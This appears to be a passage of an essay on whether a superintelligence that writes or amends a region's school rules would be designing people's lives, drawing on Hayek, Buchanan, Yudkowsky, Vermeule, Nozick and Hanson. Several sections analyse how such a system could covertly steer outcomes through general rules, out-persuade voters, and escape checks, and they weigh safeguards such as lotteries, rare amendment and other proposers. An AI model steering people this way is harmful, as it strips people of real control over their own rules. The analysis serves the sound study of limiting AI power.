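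In his reply, *Unmade, Amoral Orders Composed of Made, Moral Orders?* (2009), Sandefur argued that neither a firm nor a national health plan has a final decision maker. A chief executive answers to a board, the board answers to shareholders, and the stock market, which determines who the shareholders are, responds to millions of customers. A national health plan depends on both houses of Congress, the president, the courts and ultimately the voters. By Hasnas's test, neither the firm nor the plan would be a constructed order, which seems wrong. Sandefur also cited Walmart, where store managers decided on hiring and discounts under a hands-off policy that head office had chosen and could revoke at any time.

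He also denied that evolved rules treat people better than legislated ones. No central authority set up American slavery, and its defenders accused the abolitionists of meddling with a way of life too complex for outsiders to understand. In nineteenth-century California, common-law judges barred Chinese people from the courts, where Hasnas expected victims of a bad rule to challenge it.

Hasnas dropped the word "final" and now wrote that a constructed order is distinguished by "a human agency authorized to make collective choices for the entire order". He also distinguished orders from the actions within them. Nearly every human action is planned, so the kind of order depends on whether anyone has authority over how the actions fit together. An observer who turns from a firm to a market is looking at a different order, and has not changed a constructed order into a spontaneous one. Similarly,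 the citizens of the United States form a constructed order because their government makes choices for all of them, while the world's states form a spontaneous order.

This seems to answer Sandefur's first problem, because a person can say which order she means and then ask who, if anyone, makes decisions for it. The historical dispute was settled less clearly. Hasnas pointed out that slaveholders turned to legislation such as the Fugitive Slave Act once public opinion began to shift, and that Jim Crow laws enforced oppression that markets and courts would not have sustained. Sandefur and Hasnas both cited real cases, which suggest that people can use either evolved law or legislation to shut others out.

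The economist Daniel Klein defended Hayek by reading "spontaneous" as often being code for "free", so that the question becomes whether people act voluntarily or under coercion. That would change the verdict on the superintelligence's five schools. Klein would presumably ask whether the superintelligence stopped anyone from founding a sixth, and if it did not, he would have much less to object to. His reading doesn't account for the possibility that the other families might still never think of a sixth school.

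Caldwell's *Making Sense of Hayek on Spontaneous Order* (2009) distinguishes proposing a rule from selecting it. Anyone, including Hayek, may propose a new rule, which people then try out and either keep or drop. Caldwell conceded that Hayek's model constitution goes well beyond the piecemeal changes Hayek usually favoured. He was content to tell a spontaneous order from a designed one by knowing it when he saw it, as when Paris gets fed though nobody plans it.

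Sandefur answered that this doesn't help an official who must vote on a programme to feed Paris. Hasnas agreed, but thought Sandefur had already conceded his point by using this example. He argued that the official is taking part in a constructed order, because the result binds everyone whichever way the official votes. He saw spontaneous order as a reason not to decide some matters by such votes.

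### Applying the test to a superintelligence that can amend the rules

Under the literal wording of Hasnas's revised test, a superintelligence could never count as the maker of an order, because it is not a human agency. But his reasoning does not depend on the decider being human, and elsewhere in the same reply he wrote of a "guiding intelligence".

If the superintelligence could amend any school rule at any time and in any way, the region would resemble Walmart. The region's founders would decide a great deal, as Walmart's store managers do, but only with permission that someone else could withdraw. Hasnas wrote in a footnote that Walmart's larger order remains constructed however much it leaves to local managers. The region's schools would likewise form a constructed order with plenty of freedom inside it, even if the superintelligence never amended a rule.

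Hasnas's verdict applies to every country with a legislature, so it cannot show that a superintelligence would design people's options in a way that a parliament does not.

Under Hayek's conditions, a legislature may make only general rules for future cases, so it cannot give orders to a single school the way Walmart's head office can tell one store to cut the price of one lamp. If the superintelligence worked under the same restriction, a founder would know that it could not single her out. It also could not correct one result it disliked without changing the terms for everybody. The extent of its power therefore depends on what kinds of amendment it may make, as well as on whether it may amend the rules at all.

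Someone other than the superintelligence would have to enforce that restriction. Hayek gave this job to a court. If the superintelligence decided for itself whether its amendments were general enough, the founders would have to trust its judgment.

### Whether every order is choice architecture

In the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view, efforts to keep an order undesigned cannot succeed. In *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015), he argued that it is pointless to object to choice architecture as such. A nudge, in this literature, is an influence on people's choices that leaves their options open. Sunstein wrote that nature and the weather nudge, and "so do spontaneous orders and invisible hands". His book *The Ethics of Influence* (2016) adds a steep hill and a romantic moon to the list, and he repeats the claim almost word for word in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1* (2025).

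In the book, Sunstein also argues that anyone who wants spontaneous orders wants a state that performs certain tasks, and that the state will set defaults as it performs them. Suppose a school in the region closes in March and its contract with parents does not mention refunds. Some rule has to settle who keeps the fees for the summer term. Few parents will have thought about this beforehand, so most will get whatever the rule provides.

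In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) replies that Sunstein uses the term so broadly that it no longer distinguishes anything. Every city has a layout, but that does not make urban planning inevitable. Many old towns took shape as residents built around one obstacle after another. Koralus sees no gain in calling that planning, or in calling the uncharted Amazon garden architecture. He also doubts that framing sways every choice, because researchers have to work hard to find strong framing effects, and some of these fade as people gain experience.

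Sunstein's argument also depends on the premise that there is no real difference between doing something and letting it happen. If so, an official who leaves a default alone has chosen it as surely as one who wrote it. Koralus answers that, whatever may be true of individual morality, any government that is not totalitarian has to recognize the difference. A liberal government must leave many things alone because it has no right to stop them.

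That reply works for a government because a constitution, courts and voters deny it the right to decide. It would be weaker coming from a superintelligence that could change any default in the region without effort and held back only because it preferred to. Parents could reasonably ask why it had left the refund rule as it was. It could say that the decision was not its to make only if someone else had the authority to make it.

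Koralus's second reply is about change over time. Science and markets are processes of decentralized learning, in which many people try things and respond to the results. He values them less for what they have produced so far than for their capacity to correct themselves. He gives the example of pensions. For much of the twentieth century, many employers provided pensions that required almost no decisions, so workers did well by accepting whatever they got. When the schemes changed, that habit began to hurt them. A new default that enrols everyone in an index fund may suit most people today but still leave them unpractised at making decisions when conditions change again. Koralus therefore judges a default partly by how it affects people's ability to adapt.

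He worries most about centrally controlled AI advisers. If an adviser gives each person different nudges, citizens lose the shared experience they would need to criticize the policy. And if people see most decisions through one system's model of the world, they learn less from the world itself.

The point about self-correction holds for options but does not extend easily to rules. A badly run school loses pupils, but a rule that bars a whole group from founding schools may face no similar pressure, because the people it harms have no way to register the harm. Sandefur made a similar point about walled communities that each live by their own customs. Competition between them can improve the customs only if residents may leave. In *The Light "Between the Lines" Is Doing All the Work*, he argued that a guaranteed right to leave is a universal principle that somebody has to bring in from outside.

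### Rules that people agree to

So somebody has to decide at least some of the rules. diZerega (2025) makes the same point about property in *Developing Hayekian Insights on Social Science*. A market governs how people exchange rights but cannot determine which rights exist. In the American South before the Civil War, an owner could sell a slave or a pig but could legally kill only the pig, and trading would not have created or removed that difference.

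diZerega would leave such matters to democracy, which he considers a spontaneous order in its own right. Its procedures are explicit and apply equally to everyone, and the outcome emerges from the whole process of argument and voting, so that "no one rules". Hasnas would call the same legislature constructed, because its decisions bind all. They disagree about whether many people voting amount to one decider. But in either description no participant can count on getting the rule he wants, and a superintelligence with the sole right to amend could.

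James Buchanan judged a rule by whether the people who live under it agree to it, and thought it hardly mattered whether the rule evolved or someone designed it. He criticized Hayek for trusting evolved rules too much, since a rule can survive for centuries without being good for those who follow it. Peart and Levy (2008) trace this disagreement to the role of discussion in a constitutional order. Buchanan held that people can discuss their rules and deliberately change them without threatening their freedom, so long as they consent to the change.

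Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out the theory in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In principle everyone must agree to the basic rules, so that anyone who would lose by a rule can refuse it. Agreement is easier to reach on lasting rules, because people do not know what position they will later be in. A parent who cannot tell whether her child will learn quickly or slowly has reason to want admission rules that are fair to both kinds of children.

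People can agree unanimously to make everyday decisions by a lower threshold. For Buchanan and Tullock, the best threshold minimizes the sum of two costs. External costs are what a person expects to lose from decisions that others make against her wishes, and they fall as the required share of votes rises. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement, and they rise steeply as the threshold approaches unanimity, where any single voter can hold out for a better deal.

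Suppose the required share is *k*, external costs are 100(1 − *k*), and decision costs are 10/(1 − *k*). Total cost is lowest when (1 − *k*)² = 0.1, which puts the threshold at about 68%. If easier bargaining cut decision costs to a tenth, the condition would be (1 − *k*)² = 0.01 and the threshold would rise to 90%.

A superintelligence could make bargaining take very little time or effort, by finding a compromise that each of the 10,000 families would accept and explaining it to all of them in an afternoon. By Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning, the region should then require nearly unanimous agreement, and nobody would have to live under school rules she had refused.

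### Agreement with a very persuasive proposer

A higher voting threshold lowers external costs only because people vote against rules that would harm them. If the superintelligence could talk nearly anyone into nearly anything, people would seldom vote against such rules, and requiring unanimity would protect them no better than requiring a bare majority.

Some made-up figures show how much value a vote could lose as evidence that a rule is beneficial. Suppose the families, left to themselves, would have an 80% chance of approving a beneficial rule and a 20% chance of approving a harmful one. An observer who starts out 50% confident that a rule is beneficial should be 80% confident after the families approve it. Now suppose the superintelligence argues for whatever it proposes, and the chance of approval rises to 99% for beneficial rules and 95% for harmful ones. After an approval, the same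 observer should be only about 51% confident.

A benevolent superintelligence would not propose harmful rules on purpose, so the approved rules might all be good. But the observer would be relying on that benevolence and would learn almost nothing from the vote.

Persuasion doesn't always undermine consent. If a parent votes for a reserve requirement because the superintelligence has shown her how many schools failed without one, she has a better reason for her vote than she had before. Buchanan's view that people form their preferences as they choose makes it difficult to separate good persuasion from bad by asking whether she ended up with the rule she really wanted. If he is right, she may have had no settled preference before she was persuaded, and the judgment has to depend more on whether the process was fair.

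Others besides the superintelligence should be able to make proposals, because Romer and Rosenthal's model showed that a sole proposer can exploit a bad fallback, the outcome if voters refuse, even when every voter is perfectly informed. A refusal should leave the families with school rules they can live with. The superintelligence should present any argument it makes in the same words to everyone, so that neighbours can compare notes and a sceptic can answer it in public. The families could also vote again some years later, after the superintelligence had said nothing on the subject for a time.

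The most revealing check would be whether the superintelligence could have won the vote for the opposite rule. If it could have persuaded 9,500 families to set a minimum school size of 300 pupils, and could equally have persuaded 9,500 to have no minimum, then it decided the rule by choosing which case to argue.

It could avoid this by staying out of the discussion, but that could leave people without facts they need. If it knew that a popular funding rule would bankrupt the village schools within two years, most families would want it to say so. Koralus suggests that AI systems should ask questions that help people think, as Socrates did, and should not steer them towards answers. That would be better than advocacy, though a questioner who can tell where each question will lead still has a good deal of influence over the conclusion. Consent would probably mean most if the superintelligence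 stated facts when asked and left the drafting and advocacy to others.

### When setting rules amounts to design

An order with designed rules is not necessarily designed itself. Whoever decided how a bishop moves in chess did not choose the moves in the games that followed. Sunstein's claim that all rules influence choices is true, but it does not distinguish a legislator's influence from that of a steep hill, which also affects where people choose to walk.

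As Hayek accepted, a rule-maker designs the general character of what can grow. For example, it can rule out village schools by setting a minimum size that none of them can meet. It also designs the options themselves if it can aim rules at particular people, or if it can keep amending the rules, with nobody else able to refuse, until it gets the results it wants.

Amending rules in this way could satisfy every formal condition that Hayek set. Suppose the superintelligence wants an orchestra school in each of the region's towns. Without founding any itself, it adjusts the public funding for music teaching each year, by a general rule that applies to every school and names no town or person, until every town has an orchestra school. No single amendment looks like a command, but the superintelligence has chosen the outcome through the series. Hayek's requirement that rules serve no particular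 purpose would forbid this, although a court that saw one amendment at a time would have trouble proving the purpose.

Some legal scholars doubt that any lawmaker can steer so well. *Friedrich A. Hayek, the U.S. Constitution, and Institutional Design* (Calabresi 2016) answers an article by Caryn Devins and three colleagues, who argue that every designed law sets off a spontaneous order that develops in ways the law's framers could never have imagined. If they are right, a rule-maker who writes the rules once soon loses control of the results. Watching the results and adjusting the rules can recover much of that control without any need for prediction.

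Hayek's defence of designed rules depends on the same ignorance. He could call the resulting order spontaneous because the rules' author did not know the particular facts that would determine its details, and he assumed that no author ever would.

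## When the maker of the rules can foresee the results

A human legislature may know what kinds of people a new school law will help, but it seldom knows which individuals. It cannot tell which of the region's 10,000 families will found a school, or whose child will lose a favourite teacher when one closes. A superintelligence might know both before it finished drafting the law. Founders could not predict the superintelligence in this way, so it would have a large advantage over them in planning.

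Lawmakers who hurt someone by accident can often truthfully say that they did not foresee it, but a superintelligence rarely could, even if it meant no more harm than they did.

### Impartiality and ignorance

In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) made the lawmaker's ignorance central to fair government. His chapter on planning and the rule of law contrasts formal rules with commands. The Highway Code consists of formal rules because it tells drivers how to behave on any road but not where to go. People use such rules for their own purposes. Hayek wrote that the most important criterion of formal rules is that nobody knows their concrete effects, including whom they will help.

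Hayek admitted that it sounds paradoxical to recommend a method of government because its users cannot foresee the results. He replied that being impartial means having no answer to certain questions, the kind that people would settle by tossing a coin if they had to decide. Suppose a lawgiver knows that one funding rule will put a school near a particular girl, and that another will put it near a particular boy. Choosing a rule then means choosing which child to favor. If everything were precisely foreseen, Hayek wrote, "the state could hardly do anything and remain impartial". In his view, when the lawgiver foresees a law's particular effects, the law stops being a tool for people to use and becomes one that the lawgiver uses on them.

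Read literally, the passage would stop a superintelligence with good foresight from making any rules at all. But the argument has gaps.

Hayek thought a state could foresee exactly how its actions would affect people only if it left those people no choice. That fits a government that can predict where someone will work only by assigning the job. It need not fit a superintelligence, which might predict what people will do even when nobody gives them orders.

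Hayek also moved, within one sentence, from effects that a government knows to effects that it aims at, though he relied on the difference later in the chapter. Lawmakers may know clearly how building regulations and factory laws will affect particular people in the short run. Hayek accepted such laws if they were meant to be permanent and those short-run effects were not the guiding consideration. By that standard, a superintelligence could know that a fire-safety rule would close one particular school and still pass it for the sake of fire safety. But it would struggle to prove its motive, because it could not offer the good evidence that a legislature can, which is that it did not know the rule would close the school.

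Impartiality can also mean giving everyone's interests equal weight, which a rule-maker can do even if it knows who will gain and who will lose. Suppose one rule would make 9,000 families better off by 10 points each and 1,000 worse off by 20, while another would make all 10,000 better off by 5. The first rule has the higher average gain (7 points rather than 5), but the second is better for the families who do worst. A superintelligence that knew every name could judge the rules by either standard, the average or the worst-off, without favouritism. It would still have to choose a standard, and Hayek would say that it had imposed its own values. But a legislature that knew only the totals, and none of the names, would have to make the same choice.

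### What founders need to foresee

Foresight weakens the chapter's economic argument much less. People can make full use of what they know about their own circumstances only if they can predict what the state will do, and they cannot predict it if the state adapts its actions to the needs of the moment. Hayek concluded that the more the state plans, the harder it becomes for individuals to plan. A school founder who signs a ten-year lease wants to know that the minimum size for a school will still be 40 pupils in the sixth year. Even if the superintelligence would change the minimum only for an excellent reason, she cannot plan for the change unless she can anticipate that reason.

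The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reached the same idea in *Free to Optimize* (2009) by thinking about judges. He had assumed that their duty to follow precedent was merely respect for the past, since later judges ought to know more than earlier ones. He changed his mind when he learned the usual rationale, that people can sign contracts and make plans only if they can predict the law. On this view, the law exists to give people a predictable setting in which they can improve their own futures, not to make the world perfect. A commenter pointed out that Hayek had made the point earlier.

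### The missing $250

Yudkowsky wrote about being helped by a much stronger mind. He defined optimizing as steering the future towards outcomes one prefers, so anyone who helps a person is also steering that person's future. Human helpers cannot steer very precisely, and they leave the person plenty to do. A superintelligence could help so thoroughly that a person's choices no longer affected the outcome, or so reliably that she stopped trying, as some heirs to large trust funds do. Yudkowsky considered having the superintelligence pretend that no help would come, so that people would keep trying. He rejected this because people want to steer their own lives, not merely believe that they do.

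Yudkowsky illustrated the loss of control with money. An AI predicts that a man will make $999,750 if it leaves him alone. Its goal is for him to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives him $250, and he earns the rest as predicted. Yudkowsky describes two views of how much the man achieved.

On one view he made 99.975% of the money himself. The AI gave him $250 and left, and if he had then stopped working, that is all he would have had.

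On the other view, his work made no difference. If he were going to stop working, the AI would have foreseen it and given him the whole million. This view assumes that the forecast already reflects his decision. Some people reason in the same way about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone.

The AI's policy resembles a welfare benefit that shrinks by a dollar for every dollar the recipient earns. Anyone who would earn less than $1,000,000 ends up with exactly $1,000,000, however hard he works. Yudkowsky compares this with a general policy of giving a flat $1,000,000, under which the man finishes with $1,999,750 and each dollar he earned added a dollar to his total. The second view therefore implies, surprisingly, that the more generous AI interfered less with his life.

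That verdict reverses if the AI gave him the million because it wanted him to have exactly $1,999,750. His work again makes no difference, even though the gift and the final sum are the same. A defender of the first view could object that the value of the man's achievement now depends on how the AI reached its decision. One commenter suggested looking instead at what the AI would have done if he had worked more or less. Nobody can observe that in a single case, but many cases might show a pattern. If 10,000 people worked very different amounts and all finished with the same sum, they could reasonably infer that the AI was making up the difference.

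### Rules that people can use

Yudkowsky's remedy draws on how people deal with gravity. They do not pray to it to spare their aeroplanes, because they know it does not adapt to anyone's needs. They learn how it works and build accordingly. A superintelligence might likewise give people a world with better rules, keep those rules stable and understandable enough to use, and otherwise not interfere. He claimed only that any alternative should be at least as good, not that this was the best form of help.

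A few weeks earlier, in *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky 2008), he had described something similar, a beneficial superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and vanishes when it is no longer needed. He added that he could not simply program this vision into an AI, because the AI's values should come from what humanity as a whole would endorse on reflection. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the preference for such a process is still Yudkowsky's own, and that many people would see the attempt to put it in charge as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that by the same reasoning George Washington was a tyrant who wanted democracy.

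The comparison with Washington fits a superintelligence that vanishes better than one that only fades into the background. People would be free to change its rules after it vanished, but if it were still in the background, it could step in when they tried.

A commenter on *Free to Optimize* doubted that the improved rules could be simple enough for people to use. Gravity follows a short equation, but the improvements people want concern things like fairness and harm, which have no short definition, so applying the rules might take intelligence. The commenter feared that people would live in a world run by an alien mind, and thought it might be better if the system at least seemed like a person, since people are used to reasoning about people.

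Yudkowsky answered that a judge's reasoning is also very complicated, but other people can predict it by thinking along similar lines. People need to be able to understand the rules, but not the process that produces them. He agreed that existing legal systems fail this test, and proposed that one person should be able to read the whole law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. Others in the discussion doubted that a just system could be so simple. When one of them proposed a tax code of about a page, another asked how it would define income.

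AI might make each instruction simple without making the law as a whole any simpler. Casey and Niblett, in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, foresee machines that translate a legislature's goals into a vast catalogue of simple commands for every possible situation. A founder might receive a clear instruction to add a second staircase but still be unable to plan ahead, because she would not know what she would be told to do if her circumstances changed. She could ask the superintelligence about each plan, but it would be advising her on rules it had written itself.

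### Choosing a rule and guaranteeing a result

Even when everyone understands a rule, its maker may have chosen it for the results it would produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a passage from Adam Smith that Hayek quoted with approval. In it, Smith mocks the "man of system", who thinks he can arrange people as a hand arranges chess pieces and forgets that each piece has its own principle of motion. A superintelligence would not forget this, and if it knew how each person would act, it could choose rules under which people would bring about the results it wanted by their own actions.

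A rule-maker can choose a rule for its predicted results, or it can make the results independent of what people do, as the AI with the $250 did. Both are kinds of authorship, and they are easy to confuse because events turn out as the author intended in either case.

Suppose the superintelligence is deciding whether a school must have at least 40 pupils or at least 100. It foresees that a dozen parents in one town will found an orchestra school if the minimum is 40, but will not try if it is 100. It likes the idea of the orchestra school, so it sets the minimum at 40 and does nothing else. It has chosen the rule for its result, but the result still depends on the parents. If they had quarrelled and given up, nobody would have stepped in, and the town would have had no orchestra school.

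The superintelligence could instead have been ready to provide a mediator, a grant and, as a last resort, a head teacher. The parents might still have done all the work themselves without needing this help, but the town would have got its orchestra school whatever they did.

A critic could reply that this difference is an illusion, because if the parents had been going to quarrel, the superintelligence would have foreseen it and chosen another rule that still led to an orchestra school. The more rules it has to choose from, the closer its choice comes to guaranteeing that result. It probably could not have found another such rule if only two were possible, but it might have with a million. Similarly, an editor who could pick from every possible novel would in effect be writing one, unlike an editor who picks from eight submissions.

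### Counting the choices

Suppose, in an invented example that none of these writers gives, that the superintelligence can choose once among 8 sets of school rules and must then leave the region alone. However well it predicts the results, it can bring about at most 8 different histories. Picking one of 8 takes three yes-or-no decisions, each worth one bit, so it has at most 3 bits of steering.

Now suppose it can choose again among the 8 every week for ten years. It then makes about 520 choices of 3 bits each, or 1,560 bits in total. The number of possible sequences has 470 digits. Many of them would lead to much the same history, because founders could hardly respond to rules that changed every week, so 1,560 bits is an upper limit.

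Deciding which of five schools each of the 10,000 families attends would take about 23,000 bits. A superintelligence that chose once among 8 rule sets would supply only 3 bits, enough to place at most about one family, even with perfect foresight. Weekly choices, totalling 1,560 bits, could place at most about 670 families.

The count must include every alternative the superintelligence considered. If it had compared a million drafts before proposing the 8, it would have chosen among a million, which is about 20 bits.

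The number of bits does not measure how much is at stake. A single bit could determine whether village schools are legal, while hundreds might determine the layout of application forms. A low count shows that the author could not have fine-tuned the result, but the result may still matter a great deal.

### Few and general rules

Constitutions already contain rules that keep rule-makers from knowing whom they will help. *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule 2001) examines several. The term "veil of ignorance" comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing who they would turn out to be. Real officials know who they are, so constitutions more often try to leave them unsure who will gain from a decision. A constitution may require laws to apply only to future conduct, cover general classes of people, last a long time,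 or take effect after a delay.

Vermeule is concerned with officials who are selfish or favour their friends. A benevolent superintelligence would have neither motive, so the devices would instead have to stop it from choosing people's goals for them.

The levy on the thatched school was general in form, but its odd conditions showed whom it was aimed at. A lawmaker who can foresee a rule's results could single someone out with innocent wording. Suppose a superintelligence requires every school to hold a year's running costs in reserve, knowing that only one founder will have enough for eleven months but not for twelve. The rule shuts her out, but a court would find nothing odd about it, because it is general, applies only to the future and uses a round number.

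Having few rules helps more, because each number or exception is another opportunity of this kind. A code that settles 20 yes-or-no questions allows its author at most 20 bits of choice. Yudkowsky's limit of a month's reading is far looser. Reading for 16 hours a day at 250 words a minute would cover about 7 million words. If the author could choose between two words with different effects just once in every thousand words, that would allow over 7,000 bits.

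The superintelligence could set the required reserve at twelve months without checking whom this would exclude. It would still know that a large reserve keeps out poorer founders and protects pupils from sudden closures, and that by not checking it would probably turn away some founders whose schools would have done well. Choosing not to predict individual outcomes is therefore still a choice whose general effects it can foresee.

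### Rare amendment

Hayek wanted rules to last so long that nobody could know whether they would help some people more than others. Vermeule doubts that this works even on human lawmakers. Lawmakers who know a rule's effects for the next few years, but can only guess at the later ones, can reasonably decide based on what they know. At the US Constitutional Convention, delegates heard that they should be fair to every class because their own descendants would end up in all of them. They still often pursued their own states' short-term interests.

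A superintelligence would foresee a rule's effects further ahead than people can. Small errors would presumably still add up until its forecasts failed, but it could choose a rule for the effects the rule would have in the years before that.

Delaying when a rule takes effect addresses this weakness by preventing the rule-maker from changing the near future. For example, under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, a change in congressional pay cannot take effect until after the next House election. Vermeule calls the idea of delaying all ordinary laws this way fanciful. Such delays would be even less practical for a superintelligence. If it could forecast reliably fifteen years ahead, a new school rule would have to wait at least that long, and children born on the day of the decision would be nearly old enough to leave school by the time it took effect.

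Amending the rules rarely would still reduce the number of choices. With one amendment a year among 8 rule sets, the superintelligence would have at most 30 bits of choice over ten years, instead of 1,560 with weekly amendments. The limit must also cover interpretation, because a superintelligence that could not amend the rules but could interpret them every week might steer almost as well. Vermeule notes that decision-makers can escape a lasting rule by deciding each case on its own facts, and that later ones can read an inconvenient precedent narrowly. In *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election, the US Supreme Court said that part of its reasoning was limited to the circumstances of that case.

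The superintelligence's responsibility for harm depends largely on whether it gives up the power to amend the rules or keeps that power without using it. If it keeps the power, it makes another choice every week it leaves a harmful rule in place. It could stop forecasting to avoid knowing about the harm, but it would know that some harmful rules would then stay in force. If it hands the power to someone else for ten years, it makes one choice, whose harms it can foresee in outline. When a rule later closes a village school, the superintelligence shares responsibility because it gave up the power, but it did not choose to let that school close.

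### Declining to forecast individual results

The superintelligence could forecast how many schools a rule would produce but refuse to work out who would found or attend them. People do something similar when they mark examinations without seeing names, or when orchestras audition candidates behind a screen. In those cases, someone else usually hides the information from the judges. A superintelligence would have to limit its own forecasts, and families could not easily check that it had done so. It would be safer to have a separate system draft the rules, with no access to records about particular families.

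Vermeule points out that reducing bias in this way also reduces information, which may be too valuable to lose. If it looked only at totals, the superintelligence might learn that a rule would close 12 schools in five years but not that one of them had the only teacher a deaf pupil could follow. Refusing to look closer would also be a choice with foreseeable effects, because the superintelligence could foresee that some children would be worse off, though not which ones. That ignorance would keep it from playing favourites, which was Hayek's concern, but would not excuse it to the parents of a child it could easily have protected.

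A lottery would give up less information. Vermeule calls randomization the most direct way to create this kind of uncertainty and finds it surprising that constitutional law hardly uses it. The superintelligence could forecast the results of all 8 rule sets in as much detail as it liked, remove the 4 that would do serious harm, and let a public draw decide among the rest. Choosing one rule set from 8 takes 3 bits of information, so the superintelligence would supply 1 bit and the draw would supply the other 2. It would know whom each of the 4 remaining rule sets favoured, but not which one would be drawn. The families could watch the draw, though they would still have to trust that the original 8 were a fair selection.

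In Hayek's account of impartiality, the lawgiver tosses a coin to decide questions he cannot answer, whereas a superintelligence would be tossing it to decide questions it could answer but thought it should not.

### Letting people ratify the rules

When people must ratify the rules, the superintelligence shares control over the outcome with the families who vote. If the superintelligence is the sole proposer, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model, the families have only a veto. If they pick among 8 drafts that other people have written, they make the whole choice, which is 3 bits. The superintelligence could regain some of that control if it decided what went on the ballot and could predict the vote on every ballot it might offer.

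A superintelligence could also remove the uncertainty among voters that Buchanan and Tullock relied on to help people agree. Before a vote on admission by examination, it could tell every parent whether their child would pass, and a rule that might have won wide agreement could then split the region into winners and losers. If it kept the forecasts to itself, the families might still agree, but the superintelligence would have proposed the rule already knowing who would win.

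The superintelligence could publish only totals, such as how many children would lose their first choice of school. Parents would then know the overall effects but not how their own child would fare. Some would still vote for a rule they would have opposed if they had seen their own forecast, and the superintelligence would know this in advance.

The superintelligence could also decline to predict the vote. Some of its proposals would then fail, and a bad rule might stay in force for another year. That harm is foreseeable, but the defeats would give the families some evidence that the outcome depended on them. If it put forward forty proposals and all of them passed, the families could not tell from the results alone whether it was very good at drafting rules or very good at predicting votes.

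## Proposals for leaving a superintelligence in charge of rules only

Several writers have described worlds in which an authority maintains the rules and leaves everything else to people. Not all of them had a superintelligence in mind, and nobody has fully tried their proposals. The proposals are still useful evidence because each writer wanted to settle as little as possible in advance. If even they had to settle a matter, a superintelligence would probably have to settle it too.

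### Many communities under one framework

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described a fantasy in which anyone can create a world and its inhabitants by imagining them. Each inhabitant may stay or leave for a world they imagine themselves, whose inhabitants have the same right to leave. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in.

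A tyrant's world would not be stable, because his subjects could all move to a copy of it without him. Worlds would also have to compete for members. Suppose a music teacher's presence is worth 100 to the other people in her world. If they offer her the equivalent of 60, people in another world who value her as highly can offer 70, and the bids will rise towards 100. Nozick concluded that people would receive about what they contribute, unless everyone in a world agreed to share by some other principle.

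The person imagining a world could cheat by filling it with people who want above all to live there, even as his slaves. Nozick therefore ruled out describing people in ways that the imaginer knows will make them want this. He allowed descriptions that have this effect without the imaginer knowing it, because the imaginer cannot exploit an effect he does not know about. A superintelligence might know a great deal about how different kinds of schooling shape the lives children come to want. If it wrote the region's school rules with that knowledge, the next generation's contentment would be poor evidence that the rules had left them free.

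The closest real-world version of this fantasy is what Nozick called the framework, a society of many communities that people may found, join if the members admit them, reshape and leave. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that a minimal state protects everyone's rights and otherwise leaves people free to join whatever associations they like. The communities can be as strict as their members wish. A commune may require everyone who stays a member to share equally, although a nation may not require this of its citizens.

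Part of the case for the framework is that human knowledge is limited. Nozick distinguished design devices, which produce one society from one plan, from filter devices, which start with many candidates and remove those that fail. Filters suit limited knowledge because people may know what they want to avoid without knowing what they are looking for. In the framework, people do the filtering themselves by leaving or changing communities they dislike, and the surviving communities give later founders better ideas to start from. Nozick insisted that people must try ideas out in practice, not just simulate them on a computer.

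That argument weakens if the designer is a superintelligence, for the same reason that Hayek's did. Nozick also argued from the differences between people. He listed Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha, Hugh Hefner, the reader's parents and several dozen others, and could not believe that one kind of society would be best for them all. Those differences would remain however intelligent the designer was. But a superintelligence could design fifty different schools as easily as one, so the differences support having many kinds of school but don't show that families should found them.

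The real world also differs from the thought experiment in that communities can invade one another, moving costs money, and some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives so that they stay. Nozick therefore wanted a central authority to prevent invasions, judge disputes between communities and enforce each person's right to leave. He did not say how people should choose or control that authority, and wrote that he had nothing special to add to the standard literature on checks and balances.

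Nozick also left open what people owe when they leave a community. The community may have paid for someone's training on the understanding that he would work there, or he may be leaving behind a family or an unserved punishment. Children pose a harder problem, because Nozick thought they must somehow learn what other ways of life exist, but a strict community might not want them to know about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away.

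Long-standing members have a different problem if their community changes, because they already have friends and a home there. Nozick suggested that people joining a community could sign a contract entitling them to compensation if its character changed, but people born there would not have signed one.

Nozick insisted that the framework "should be fixed as voluntary", so no amendment could change that. People could sign away their own freedom, even all of it, but not anyone else's, so the next generation would start free. He recognized that this rules out some choices in advance, but thought the restriction acceptable because it is so general.

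### Shared law in place of shared values

Nozick's authority keeps the peace among human beings, who are roughly equal in strength. Hanson, the economist who had argued with Yudkowsky about benevolent superintelligence, thought that law could also protect people from AIs much more capable than they are. *Prefer Law to Values* describes a workshop where experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson thought they had overlooked law, which he considered most important.

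Hanson compared the question of what people should want from robots with choosing a country to retire to. A retiree would look for people she knew, low prices, and protection against theft and violence, rather than study how the locals had answered a survey about their values. He argued that once robots are far more capable than people, people will have few skills to sell and will live off what they own, so they will mainly need robots that respect property. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he added that trade, contracts, law and treaties have long kept the peace between people who look, talk and act differently.

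Hanson's hope depends on AIs using the same law among themselves as they use with people. Presumably, an AI that helped seize a pensioner's house would weaken the rules that protect its own property. This gives AIs a reason to obey the law only if there are many of them and they could threaten one another. A single superintelligence would have no equal to fear, so its respect for the law would depend on its values. One commenter on Hanson's post similarly wrote that the law would need effective ways to stop anyone from centralizing power.

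Another commenter observed that engineers who could make an AI value obedience to the law could presumably give it other values too. The blog post *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* explains that they might want to because someone who trades with the world economy gains a lot, but would gain far more if that economy were run above all to please her. Hanson's proposal is therefore best understood as insurance against AIs whose values turn out badly.

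Under the proposal, people would also start with whatever property they already own. In Hanson's future, a couple with land and shares would retire comfortably, but a 20-year-old with no savings would own nothing for the law to protect, and her labour would have lost its value.

### A superintelligence that only keeps the peace

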